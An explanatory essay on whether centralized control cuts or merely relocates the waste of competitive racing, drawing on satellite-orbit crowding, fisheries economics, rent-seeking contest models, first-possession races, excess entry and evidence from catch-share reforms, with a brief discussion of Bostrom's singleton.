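# Does centralized control reduce wasteful competitive expansion or only relocate the waste?

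## What waste and centralized control mean here

Rivals who compete for a shared resource often spend part of its value on the competition itself. Too many boats chase the same fish, or neighbouring drillers rush to pump the same oil. Putting one party in charge is an old remedy, but without rivals that party can leave the resource idle, run it badly or persist in a mistake, and people will fight over who gets control. Economists have studied parts of this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly in fisheries and monopolies. Philosophers who write about the long-term future have since raised it for whole civilizations.

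Satellite orbits are a current example. By June 2026, about 16,000 working satellites circled the Earth, more than 10,000 of them part of Starlink, the internet constellation of the American company SpaceX (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). In a filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May. This total overstates the danger, because SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry norm is 1 in 10,000. Still, every manoeuvre burns propellant, and other operators' choices cause many of them. A single satellite belonging to the Chinese operators GUOX and ZJ Lab accounted for 1,809. The problem also grows faster than the fleet, because doubling the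 number of satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

*'Data centers in space'* (Mack, 2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 the FCC cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. Chinese state media had already announced plans for an industrial-sized "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

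A satellite operator that holds back from launching leaves the profit to a competitor. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) modelled launches and debris together to estimate what would happen if every country charged the same yearly fee for each satellite in orbit. In their model, the fee raised the industry's long-run value in 2040 from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they show clearly enough that operators launch too many satellites without the fee.

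When many operators compete, they launch too many satellites, but Guyot, Rao and Rouillon (2023), in *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use*, found that a few dominant firms launch too few. They modelled two firms selling satellite internet to 10 million customers, and compared them with public systems designed to maximize total welfare. The two firms put up 31,695 satellites between them, while the best single public constellation had 45,151. The firms launch fewer because poorer service costs less to provide, and because they compete less fiercely on price when one service is plainly worse than the other. A sole private operator would end the crowding but might well make the shortage worse, though Guyot and colleagues did not model one.

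### Rent, open access and the sole owner

Rent, in the economist's sense, is the value of a resource above the necessary cost of using it. If a satellite delivers services worth $5 million and the lowest possible cost of delivering them is $3 million, its place in orbit yields $2 million of rent.

Under open access, anyone may take from a resource and nobody can exclude others. This tends to destroy rent because a new satellite operator compares its own expected revenue with its own cost and ignores the extra collision risk it puts on everyone already there. Launches continue until expected profit reaches zero, which is the equilibrium in *The Economics of Orbit Use* (2022); a planner who counts the added risk chooses a smaller fleet. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (2022) applies the same zero-profit condition to each country's satellite sector. Economists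 call it rent dissipation when rivals use up rent through the effort they spend to capture it. The idea comes from fisheries, where *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no rent.

Better technology does not necessarily help. Suppose firms will tolerate a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing a satellite, and a cheap way to clear debris becomes available. The risk falls, more launches become profitable, and firms launch until the risk is back at 0.1 percent. Even when Rao and colleagues assumed that half of all debris disappeared every year at no cost, the clean-up recovered at most 9.5 percent of the value lost to open access.

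The theoretical opposite of open access is the sole owner, a single decision-maker who both controls all use of a resource and bears all the costs of that use. The term has been in the fisheries literature since at least Scott (1955), in *The Fishery*. SpaceX operates most of the world's satellites, but it is far from being a sole owner of orbit because it can't keep others out and doesn't bear all the costs it imposes on them. Large size alone gives a firm power over prices without giving it the sole owner's incentive to take care of the resource.

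### Waste, transfers and whose aims count

Waste is value that nobody gets, whereas a transfer moves value from one party to another. If an internet provider raises its price by $10 a month and a subscriber pays, the $10 is a transfer from her to the provider. If she cancels, although the service was worth more to her than it cost to supply, that extra value is lost. Value lost this way, when a monopolist restricts output and prevents worthwhile trades, is called deadweight loss.

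The orbital fee is also a transfer, from satellite operators to governments. In Rao and colleagues' model, it would be about $235,000 per satellite per year by 2040. Society gains because the fee discourages some launches.

Transfers cause waste once people can compete for them. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, credit the economist Gordon Tullock with the 1967 insight that money spent on capturing an artificial transfer is itself a social waste. Economists use the term rent-seeking for spending to obtain or keep a privileged position without adding to output. In early versions of the theory, rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, so a monopoly costs society its deadweight loss plus an amount equal to its entire profit. Sole control of a valuable resource is a very privileged position, so anyone who proposes to create it has to consider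 what people will spend to hold it.

Any judgment of waste depends on what is counted as valuable. Guyot and colleagues count what customers would pay for satellite internet, less the cost of providing it, and by that standard the two competing firms launch too few satellites. They then also subtract environmental damage, such as harm to the ozone layer. The best fleet shrinks as the assumed damage rises, while the firms' fleet stays the same. Past roughly $150,000 of damage per satellite per year, the firms have too many satellites. Governments may use a different standard, and Guyot and colleagues grant that some would give up consumer welfare for strategic advantage.

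What counts as waste depends on the aims used to judge it, and this matters much more when the controller is powerful. A controller that cares only about computing digits of pi and has no rivals might duplicate no work, lose nothing to conflict and put every tonne of material to its chosen use. It would waste nothing by its own standard, even though everyone who wanted the material for something else would have lost all of it. Showing that centralization reduces waste therefore requires judging the single controller and the rivals it would replace by the same fixed set of aims, and the controller's own aims may be the wrong ones to use.

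### The singleton

The extreme case of centralized control is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

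The definition of a singleton is wider than "world government", and in one respect stricter. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could all qualify. So could a moral code with no central organization, if everyone followed it because its followers favour one another and can detect cheats. Bostrom also says that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and need not have the rigidity or micromanagement that people associate with large bureaucracies.

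What all singletons share, on his account, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. He names four that might be insoluble while many independent agencies remain at the top:

- dangerous arms races, which are costly even when no war follows
- a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone could have used, a prediction he takes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson
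- extreme inequality, for example if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead and used it to appropriate enormous resources
- evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a future nobody would want

But a singleton that could end an arms race might choose not to, or might end it and then do something terrible with the resources saved. Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and his list of drawbacks is nearly as long as his list of benefits. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it in these ways. Some singletons would also need much more bureaucracy, and Bostrom leaves open whether that burden would outweigh the gains from coordination. Trying to create a singleton by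 force against strong opponents could be costly and dangerous, and so could trying to prevent one in some situations. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, but he meant this as a forecast, not a recommendation.

A world is unipolar when one actor holds decisive power and multipolar when several do. These terms are looser than "singleton". A unipolar world may still fall short of a singleton because the leading actor may be unable to stop a challenger from emerging later. A sole owner has narrower control still. One company could own an entire fishery and still answer to a state, which itself answers to no higher authority.

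### How much centralization

"Centralized control" can mean several different arrangements. In the strongest, a single owner decides on every launch or boat and bears the consequences. In a weaker form, a common authority caps the total or charges a fee on each unit, but leaves other decisions to the many independent users, who keep competing within those limits. In the weakest, equals make a binding agreement and enforce it on one another, with no authority above them.

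People often confuse sole ownership, common property and open access. The Northeast Fisheries Science Center, a US government laboratory, used "sole ownership" to cover common property as well as individual private property, so a community that jointly governs its fishing ground would count as a sole owner. This makes some sense, because the community as a whole bears the costs of overfishing. The resource economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected to the reverse confusion, which treats any shared resource as open to everyone. They pointed out that groups have managed shared land and water through common rules since prehistory, and that a resource with such rules is not under open access.

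Rao and colleagues cite the Nauru Agreement as an example of an agreement among equals. Each member country leases tuna fishing rights in its own waters and charges at least a common minimum price. An orbital fee could work similarly, with each country collecting and spending its own revenue, provided they all charged the same rate.

The distinction makes a large difference to what one should expect from a single owner. Bernhard, Deschamps and Zaccour (2025), in *Managing Space Debris in the Era of Large Constellations*, modelled an international agency that removes enough debris each year to hold the stock constant and taxes operators to pay for it. They then compared operators who each maximize their own profit with operators who maximize the total. The two cases came out almost the same. The reason is visible in the equations. Once the tax covers debris, the only harm that one constellation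 still does another is to make it dodge now and then. For $n$ identical operators on equally intersecting orbits, the ratio of the jointly optimal fleet to the competitive one is

$$\frac{\psi + \tau\mu(n-1)}{\psi + 2\tau\mu(n-1)}$$

where $\psi$ measures how quickly extra satellites lose value to their owner, $\tau$ the frequency of close approaches, and $\mu$ half the cost of a manoeuvre. The paper puts $\psi$ at around one in a thousand, $\tau$ at one in a million or less, and $\mu$ below one. With three operators, the fleets differ by a fraction of one percent.

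In this model, a common authority achieves nearly all of the gain, and merging the operators into one would add almost nothing. This result assumes that the authority exists, can levy the tax and can remove debris cheaply enough to leave operators a profit. A single operator may do slightly worse than several. Guyot and colleagues found that replacing the two competing firms with one public constellation raised welfare by about $1 billion a year, while replacing them with two public constellations under common regulation raised it by $1.1 billion, because two constellations could offer different customers different service. The single constellation needed 5,291 more avoidance manoeuvres a day than the competing firms did, compared with 703 more for the regulated pair.

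No arrangement of these kinds currently binds everyone who operates in orbit. The FCC can license American constellations, but according to SpaceX, Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their contact details or their satellites' planned paths. SpaceX also concedes that no operator or country can keep orbit usable alone.

### The ledger

A comparison between one controller and many rivals needs to keep track of four quantities:

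$$G = R - C - U - E$$

$G$ is the net gain from centralizing. $R$ is the racing waste avoided, meaning the rent that rivals would otherwise have used up. $C$ is the cost of winning and keeping control, including whatever the losers spent. $U$ is the loss from restricted use and from slack, which is avoidable cost that an organization tolerates because no rival punishes it. $E$ is the loss from errors that nobody can correct. It also includes the loss from a controller's bad aims, when others judge those aims by their own.

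Each term measures the difference between centralized control and competition. Rival firms also grow slack and make mistakes, so $U$ and $E$ should include only what a single controller adds, and either could be negative. The sum excludes transfers, such as a monopolist's profit, but $C$ includes the money that firms waste trying to become the monopolist. The degree of centralization also matters, because an authority that only sets limits may secure most of $R$ while its users continue to compete, which should keep $U$ small.

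For satellites, two of the four entries have rough numbers. Rao and colleagues estimate that ending open access would be worth the equivalent of about $120 billion a year, and Guyot and colleagues put the loss from two firms' market power at about $1 billion a year. Subtracting one from the other would not show that central control is better, because the larger figure covers the whole commercial satellite industry and the smaller one covers a market of 10 million internet customers. The smaller figure also describes two firms, and a single owner might restrict use more. The other two entries have no estimates. Guyot and colleagues set aside the possibility that firms would capture their regulator, and neither study estimates the losses from a contest between the United States and China over who would run the system, or from a bad rule that no one could overturn. The equation can't settle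 the question until someone estimates those entries too.

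## How rivals use up the value of what they compete for

Racing waste has the fullest theory of the four quantities in the ledger. Much of that theory goes back to the summer of 1951, when the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry on Prince Edward Island. Lobster landings had not risen for years, although there were many more traps and fishermen, and the fishermen earned little. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, describe how Gordon went from that survey to the general theory he published in 1954.

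Gordon's explanation was that nobody owned the fishing grounds. As with satellite launches, people keep adding boats until the rent is gone, because each new boat catches some fish that others would have caught, and its buyer ignores their loss. He thought the same thing happened on common pasture and in oil fields.

His algebra is short. Let $P$ be the fish population, $E$ the fishing effort and $L$ the yearly catch. Fishing lowers the population, so $P = a - bL$, and the catch depends on both effort and population, so $L = cEP$. Together these give $L = caE/(1 + cbE)$, a catch that grows ever more slowly as effort rises but never falls. The biologist Milner Schaefer changed the first equation in 1957. In his version a population grows fastest at a middling size, and a catch that can continue year after year satisfies $L = kP(M - P)$, where $M$ is the population without fishing. Combining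 this with $L = cEP$ gives

$$L = cME - \frac{c^2}{k}E^2$$

With this curve, too many boats eventually bring in fewer fish than a smaller fleet would.

### One fishery in numbers

Suppose $E$ boats together land fish worth $100E - E^2$ thousand dollars a year, and each boat costs 20 thousand dollars a year to run, including crew. The price of fish does not depend on the size of the catch.

A sole owner adds boats as long as each one raises total revenue by more than its cost of 20. With $E$ boats fishing, an extra boat adds about $100 - 2E$, so the owner stops at 40 boats. They land fish worth 2,400 at a cost of 800, which leaves a rent of 1,600.

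Under open access, a 41st boat would earn its owner 59 and cost 20, a profit of 39. But it would reduce the other 40 boats' revenue by 40 in total, so the fishery's revenue would rise by only 19, which is 1 less than the boat costs. Owners keep adding boats until the average boat earns only its cost, $100 - E = 20$, at 80 boats. The fleet then lands fish worth 1,600 and costs 1,600, leaving no rent. It has twice as many boats as under the sole owner and lands a third less fish. In Schaefer's model, the fish population would be at 20 percent of its unfished level, compared with 60 percent under the sole owner.

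Between these extremes are cases where $n$ independent fleets each choose their own number of boats. A fleet of $e$ boats earns $e(80 - E)$ after costs, where $E$ is the total number of boats in all the fleets. Its best choice, given what the others do, is $e = 80 - E$. When all the fleets choose this way, each has $80/(n+1)$ boats, the total is $80n/(n+1)$, and their combined rent is $6400n/(n+1)^2$.

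| Who fishes | Boats | Value of catch | Cost | Rent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 40 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Two fleets | 53.3 | 2,489 | 1,067 | 1,422 |
| Three fleets | 60 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Nine fleets | 72 | 2,016 | 1,440 | 576 |
| Open access | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

Three fleets land exactly as much as the sole owner does, but they use 20 more boats. These unnecessary boats use up a quarter of the rent, a loss that landings alone would not reveal.

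This analysis assumes that the cost of 20 equals the value the boats and crews could produce elsewhere. If the surplus fishermen would otherwise be unemployed, society loses less than the table shows.

### Scott's owner and Hardin's herdsmen

Gordon compared the open fishery with one run by an owner who maximizes rent. Anthony Scott replied in an article a year later that this owner must also be patient. On Gordon's assumptions, extra boats reduce the catch only by shrinking the fish population, so the damage appears in later seasons. An owner who cares only about the current season would therefore fish just as hard as boats do under open access. In NAAFE's *Tribute to Anthony Scott*, a speech for the article's fiftieth anniversary, a former student who became Scott's co-author credits the article with founding modern fisheries economics because it treats a fish stock as an asset to manage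 over time.

Centralized control preserves a fishery's rent only if it is secure as well as undivided. Someone who holds a one-year concession, or who expects a rival to seize the fishery soon, has little reason to leave fish in the sea.

The popular version of the argument is Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay in *Science*. Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains by adding another animal but together they ruin the grass. His real subject was human population growth, and he wanted coercive limits on it. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, argues that Hardin got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed individual freedom in a world of limited carrying capacity, whereas Gordon and Scott blamed the absence of exclusive rights. Waste doesn't require a large population, because two fishers are enough to waste part of a fishery's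 value. Nor is a large population enough to cause waste, since an owner who can exclude others has good reason to look after a resource that many people want.

If freedom is the problem, an authority has to restrain people, but if Gordon and Scott are right, it may be enough to decide who owns what. Hardin later narrowed his claim to an "unmanaged commons" in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

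Both sides agree that voluntary restraint by one competitor doesn't help much. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon by two US government biologists, Gilbert and O'Malley, who wrote that whatever fish a canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

### Contests for a fixed prize

Fishing boats catch fish, but many rivals spend money on things that only improve their own chances of winning, such as lawyers, lobbyists or weapons. Economists model this as a contest, in which each rival's chance or share of a prize depends on its spending relative to the others, and nobody gets the spending back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the model to lawsuits, wars and bids to host the Olympic Games, among other things.

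In the simplest version, which Tullock introduced, a rival that spends $x_i$ out of a total of $X$ wins a prize worth $V$ with probability $x_i/X$. Its expected profit is

$$\frac{x_i}{X}V - x_i$$

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by $(X - x_i)/X^2$, so it keeps spending until $V(X - x_i)/X^2 = 1$. If all $n$ rivals are alike, then $X = nx$. Substituting this in gives $x = (n-1)V/n^2$ for each rival, and for all of them together

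$$X = \frac{n-1}{n}V$$

Two rivals for a prize of $100 million spend $25 million each, half the prize in total. Ten rivals spend $9 million each, which uses up 90 percent of the prize. The winner comes out $91 million ahead, but the average gain across all ten is only $1 million.

The fishery is also a contest of this kind, since each fleet's share of the revenue equals its share of the boats, but the size of the prize depends on the total number of boats. The first boats produce most of the catch, and even a sole owner needs 40 of them. Two fleets therefore lose only 11 percent of the rent, while two rivals for a fixed prize lose half of its value.

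How far centralization should go depends on what the rivals' spending achieves. In the fishery, where spending is mostly productive, cutting nine fleets to two recovers 53 percent of the maximum rent, and going from two to one recovers another 11 percent, so reducing the number of owners to a few captures most of the benefit. In the fixed-prize contest, where spending only buys position, cutting ten rivals to two saves 40 percent of the prize, and removing the last competitor saves another 50 percent, so most of the saving comes from ending the race altogether.

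### Why rivals spend less than the prize, or all of it

Rivals spend less in total when one is more effective than the other. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, show that two rivals who get effects $a_1$ and $a_2$ from each dollar use up a share $2a_1a_2/(a_1 + a_2)^2$ of the prize. Equal rivals use up half. If one is three times as effective as the other, the share falls to 37.5 percent, and at nine times it falls to 18 percent, because the weaker rival has little chance of winning and the stronger one can spend little and still beat it. The loss rises again when many strong rivals can join, because they compete with one another while the weak ones drop out or hardly matter.

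Something similar happens among fishermen. Suppose 30 of the boats in the example cost 10 a year to run instead of 20. Under open access the fleet still grows to 80, because the last boats to join still cost 20, but the 30 cheaper boats earn a profit of 10 each, or 300 in total. A sole owner with the same boats would earn 1,900.

Luck also reduces the waste. Suppose that spending 1 percent more raises a rival's weight in the draw by only $r$ percent, where $r$ is less than one. Total spending then falls to $r(n-1)V/n$. At $r = 0.5$, two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize's value, and any larger number spends no more than half. At $r = 0$, the winner is chosen purely by chance, so nobody has a reason to spend anything.

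Rising costs of effort can do the same. If twice the effort costs four times as much, the algebra is the same as for $r = 0.5$, and spending halves. In this model, rivals spend the same share of the prize however big it is, but that result depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models a large field in which a fixed fraction of entrants win and random noise affects which ones. With the same rising costs, doubling the value of winning doubles the share of it spent on effort, so rising costs protect the value of small prizes well but protect very large ones much less.

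*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals never use up the whole prize in a multi-round contest that can end after a finite number of battles. The upper limit on how much they use up approaches the full prize as the minimum number of battles increases.

Several other factors can increase the waste, including the cost of entering the contest. Suppose a rival for the $100 million prize must first spend $4 million to take part. Five rivals enter, because each then expects to gain $4 million from the contest, which just covers the entry cost. Together they spend $80 million competing and $20 million on entry. If entry costs $25 million, only two enter, and they spend $50 million competing and $50 million on entry. In both cases, total spending equals the value of the prize. Cornes and Hartley show that total spending approaches the full prize as the entry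 cost shrinks towards zero, even when rivals differ and returns to spending are weak. A small number of visible rivals therefore doesn't prove that the waste is small, because high entry costs may be keeping others out.

The order of moves also affects how much rivals spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when rivals act one after another, even a few of them together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. In *Search Contests* (2026), each rival keeps paying for draws, as a laboratory might test compounds, until it has a good enough result. The rivals' expected total spending equals the value of the prize, however many take part. If a draw costs $1 million and the prize is $100 million, two rivals make 50 draws each on average, and ten rivals make 10 each.

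Rational rivals would not, on average, spend more in total than the prize is worth, since any of them could stay out. But Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, find that when there are more than two rivals, overconfidence can push total spending above the prize's value, and that it leads more rivals to compete. With two equally capable rivals, overconfidence makes both spend less.

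These models can justify almost any estimate of the waste from racing, from nothing to the entire prize. Early theories of rent-seeking assumed that rivals spend the entire prize. According to Cornes and Hartley, Tullock himself objected that this assumption can "explain too much", and gave examples in which spending seemed to fall far short of the prize. Without evidence of what rivals actually spend, the size of a prize is therefore a poor measure of what a single controller would save.

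### Arriving too early

Rivals can also waste a prize by taking it too soon, even if they duplicate nothing. This happens when the law gives a resource to whoever takes possession of it first.

A hypothetical plot of land costs $10,000 to clear and settle. It would earn $200 in its first year, and this income would rise by 3 percent a year as towns and railways come closer. At an interest rate of 5 percent, all its future income is worth $200/(0.05 − 0.03), or $10,000, today. An owner with secure title would wait to settle it, because interest on $10,000 is $500 a year and the land would earn only $200. After about 31 years, the income would reach $500 and the land would be worth $25,000. Settling it then would yield a gain of $15,000, which is worth about $3,300 today.

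Without title, nobody can wait that long. A settler who planned to arrive in year 31 would find someone there who came in year 30, and that person would have lost out to someone who came in year 29. Settlers keep moving their arrival earlier until claiming the land is worth no more than it costs. In this example, that point is today. The $3,300 is lost even though there is only one settler and one farm, with no visible duplication.

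Yoram Barzel argued in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) that rivals racing for a reward innovate before it is worth the cost. David Haddock extended the argument to first possession in general in *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986), and Terry Anderson and Peter J. Hill applied it to the American frontier in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990). The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers 160 acres if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years, so a family that waited for farming to become profitable risked finding the land taken.

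Differences between rivals also preserve some of the value here. If one settler can clear the plot for $10,000 and everyone else needs $12,000, she can wait about six years, until just before the others would come. Her gain is worth about $1,500 today, a little under half of what secure title would have given her.

A frontier can have many owners and still avoid this waste, as long as each plot has an owner who can keep others out and doesn't have to use it immediately. A government could auction the titles decades ahead to a thousand buyers, and each could wait for the right year. But if it hands out titles in some other way, people may race for the titles instead.

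### When competition is worth its cost

In the fishery example, extra boats never made fish cheaper because the price was constant, and in the contest, spending left nothing useful behind. Business rivals, however, often cut prices, and a company that loses a race may leave a factory or a trained workforce that others can use. If half of what rivals spend has lasting value to other people, two rivals for a $100 million prize waste $25 million instead of $50 million. Corchón concludes that a planner would stop many contests over monopoly rights but might subsidize contests in research.

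Even ordinary business competition can attract too many firms, however. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, consider firms that each pay a set-up cost to enter a market and then compete. Let $W$ be the total value to buyers and firms after all costs, $N$ the number of firms, $\pi$ the profit of each, $q$ its output, $P$ the price and $c'$ the cost of producing one more unit. The effect of one more firm is

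$$\frac{dW}{dN} = \pi + N(P - c')\frac{dq}{dN}$$

The entrant considers only the first term, its own profit. The second term is negative if existing firms sell less when a new one arrives, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing. Buyers valued the units those firms no longer sell at more than they cost to make, so society bears a loss that the entrant ignores. The new firm is like the 41st boat, except that it also lowers the price.

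The number of excess firms can be large. In their example, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each firm chooses its output given what the others produce. Seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. But the loss from having too many firms is modest. Having seven firms instead of three loses 7.8 percent of the potential surplus, which is the value the market would create if the product sold for what it costs to make and firms had no setup costs.

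The same formulas show what would happen if a single firm took over this market and set its own price:

| Firms | Set-up costs | Deadweight loss | Surplus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1% | 25.0% | 71.9% |
| Three | 9.4% | 6.2% | 84.4% |
| Seven | 21.9% | 1.6% | 76.6% |

Replacing seven firms with one saves set-up costs worth almost 19 percent of the potential surplus, but higher prices lose over 23 percent of it. Centralizing therefore makes things worse, even though there was too much duplication with seven firms. A planner who limited entry to three firms would do better than either one firm or seven.

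Entry isn't always excessive. If firms take the market price as given once they have entered, free entry produces the right number of firms, because the sales that an entrant displaces were worth only what they cost. If buyers value variety, a new firm may create benefits it can't charge for, and too few may enter. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) show in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* that too few firms also enter when a newcomer enlarges its rivals' business. The loss from excess entry disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided that prices fall towards cost as the number of firms grows.

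That last condition fails when rivals avoid competing on price. Mankiw and Whinston consider firms that can enter freely but all charge the monopoly price, like members of a cartel. Extra firms do nothing for buyers, yet firms keep entering until set-up costs use up the entire monopoly profit. When each set-up cost is small, this wastes half of the potential surplus. A single owner would clearly be an improvement here, since buyers would pay the same price and only one firm would pay to set up.

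## What happened when races for fish and oil were ended

A limit on the total catch can protect fish without ending the race to catch them. In the early 1990s, regulators capped the yearly halibut catch off Alaska, and the fleet landed it within a few days because every crew wanted to catch its fish before the fleet reached the cap. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, describe crowded fishing grounds, lost gear and crews with a reason to take risks at sea. Processing plants received so much hurriedly handled fish at once that they froze most of it, which lowered the price. The fleet also sometimes exceeded the cap because officials struggled to manage such a short season.

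A cap on the total catch makes a fishery more like a contest for a fixed prize. A skipper who buys a faster boat lands more halibut, but the extra fish come out of other crews' catches. If every skipper buys one, nobody's catch grows and the season ends sooner.

In 1995 the US government gave individual fishermen fixed percentages of the capped halibut catch, based on their past fishing. Economists call these catch shares, a term that also covers shares assigned to groups. A faster boat no longer brought its owner more fish, so a skipper could wait for better weather or a better price. Fishermen with high costs could also sell their shares to those with lower costs.

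The season grew from a few days to more than eight months. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016) estimates that boats fished on about 1 percent of the possible days before the change and on 68 to 75 percent afterwards. The season was still that long in 2024, when it ran from 15 March to 7 December (NOAA Fisheries, 2024).

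By 2014 the number of halibut vessels had fallen by 73 percent. This is indirect evidence of lower costs, but quotas may not be the only cause. Szymkowiak and colleagues note that they had no similar fishery without quotas to compare with, and that shrinking catch limits also gave people a reason to pool their fish on fewer boats. The evidence on safety is weaker. In a workshop with 18 people from the fishery, participants said they could now avoid bad weather and sleep more at sea. A federal safety assessment also found that hazards had probably fallen somewhat, but deaths continued.

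British Columbia gave its halibut vessels individual quotas in 1991, four years before Alaska did. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, cites research showing that Canadian wholesalers then sold 94 percent of the catch fresh, up from 42 percent, and that the price premium over Alaskan halibut rose from 15 to 70 percent. Part of that premium probably came from the shortage of fresh halibut while Alaskan fish still arrived frozen, so Alaskan fishers couldn't expect the same rise when they got quotas.

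Their own estimates for Alaska depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Halibut revenue had averaged $54 million a year. Catch shares added about $25 million a year to it when measured against an index of world seafood prices, but only $9 million when measured against a blend of other American fisheries. Even the smaller gain could be chance, since more than a third of the comparison fisheries had relatively larger price changes without any such reform at the time.

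In Alaska's halibut fishery, regulators set the catch cap and the season dates, and thousands of people decided when and how to fish. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* counts 2,772 shareholders and 1,090 halibut vessels in 2010. The fishery council also limited how much quota one person could own and how much one vessel could catch, even though this gave up some of the possible savings. Alaska therefore stopped much of the waste from racing without creating a sole owner who could hold back fish to raise the price.

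### Season length in 39 American fisheries

Halibut might have been an unusually easy case, because few fisheries had such a short season. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, examined 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares, including halibut. They matched each to a similar fishery without catch shares and compared how evenly landings were spread across the months before and after the change. On average, catch shares lengthened the season.

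At the 5 percent significance level, seasons became longer in 19 fisheries and shorter in seven, with no clear change in the other 13. The same three economists write in *Slowing the race to fish* that the shorter seasons were a big surprise. All seven fisheries were for groundfish, species that live near the seabed, in New England or off the Pacific coast, where one boat can often catch several species. New England's cod season became longer while the seasons for haddock, redfish and two kinds of flounder became shorter, probably because crews that spread their cod fishing over the year have to fit their other fishing around it.

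A shorter season isn't always more wasteful. Some fish are cheap to catch when they gather to spawn, so a fleet with secure shares may choose to take most of its catch then. It might even accept a lower price in return for lower costs.

The effect on prices is less certain than the effect on season length. Birkenbach and colleagues found clear price rises in 12 of 29 fisheries and clear falls in five when they compared prices with the world index. When they compared prices with blends of other American fisheries, they found clear rises in only two of 36 and clear falls in three. All three falls were for groupers in the Gulf of Mexico, where catch shares began three months before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The world-index results add up to a revenue gain of roughly 17 percent, but the more cautious of their two margins of error includes zero.

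These studies show that catch shares usually slow the race to fish, but not how much rent this saves. Higher prices would be only part of the saving, and a fishery whose prices stayed the same could still have gained a lot by running fewer boats.

### Whether the fish recovered

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had tradable individual quotas by the end of that period. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch up to then. By this definition, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, but the rate among fisheries with tradable quotas was about half the rate among the rest. They estimated that if all fisheries had switched to such quotas in 1970, only 9 percent would have been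 collapsed by 2003.

Governments may have introduced quotas mainly where fish were already doing better. Costello and his co-authors tried to allow for this by matching fisheries in the same ecosystem or with related species, and by following individual fisheries over time. In the matched comparisons, collapses rose by about half a percentage point a year in fisheries without quotas, and the benefit from each additional year of quotas roughly cancelled that rise.

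Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, argue that this still doesn't show that quotas prevented collapse. A government may adopt quotas because a healthy fishery has money to share out, or because a failing one needs rescue. They found that fisheries that later adopted quotas or other property rights were already developing differently from the others. They also object that the earlier study can't separate the effect of tradable shares from that of the accompanying cap. This matters a great deal here because a cap requires a central authority, whereas the shares leave decisions with many users.

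Catches are also a poor guide to how many fish are in the sea. If a regulator sharply cuts the catch limit to protect a stock, the stock can look collapsed, and better record-keeping can make catches appear to recover.

To better isolate the effect of fishing quotas, Isaksen and Richter predicted which countries would adopt them from those countries' use of quotas for other things, such as forests, water and pollution. Both this method and a more conventional one suggested that property rights make fish stocks less likely to collapse. The benefit appeared only after about a decade, and the estimated reduction in risk was about 7 percent after 15 years and 21 percent after 26. It was larger where people could trade their quotas and the country protected ownership well. But if governments that favor quotas are also better at enforcing ordinary catch limits, this method would overstate the benefit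 of quotas.

Studies that estimate fish numbers more directly are less encouraging. Isaksen and Richter had such data for a small group of fisheries, where the pattern was similar but not statistically significant. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) compared 345 stocks and, as Isaksen and Richter interpret the results, found no strong link between catch shares and the size of fish populations, although severe overfishing seemed rarer. A later study found that tradable quotas helped overfished stocks but made no difference to healthy ones.

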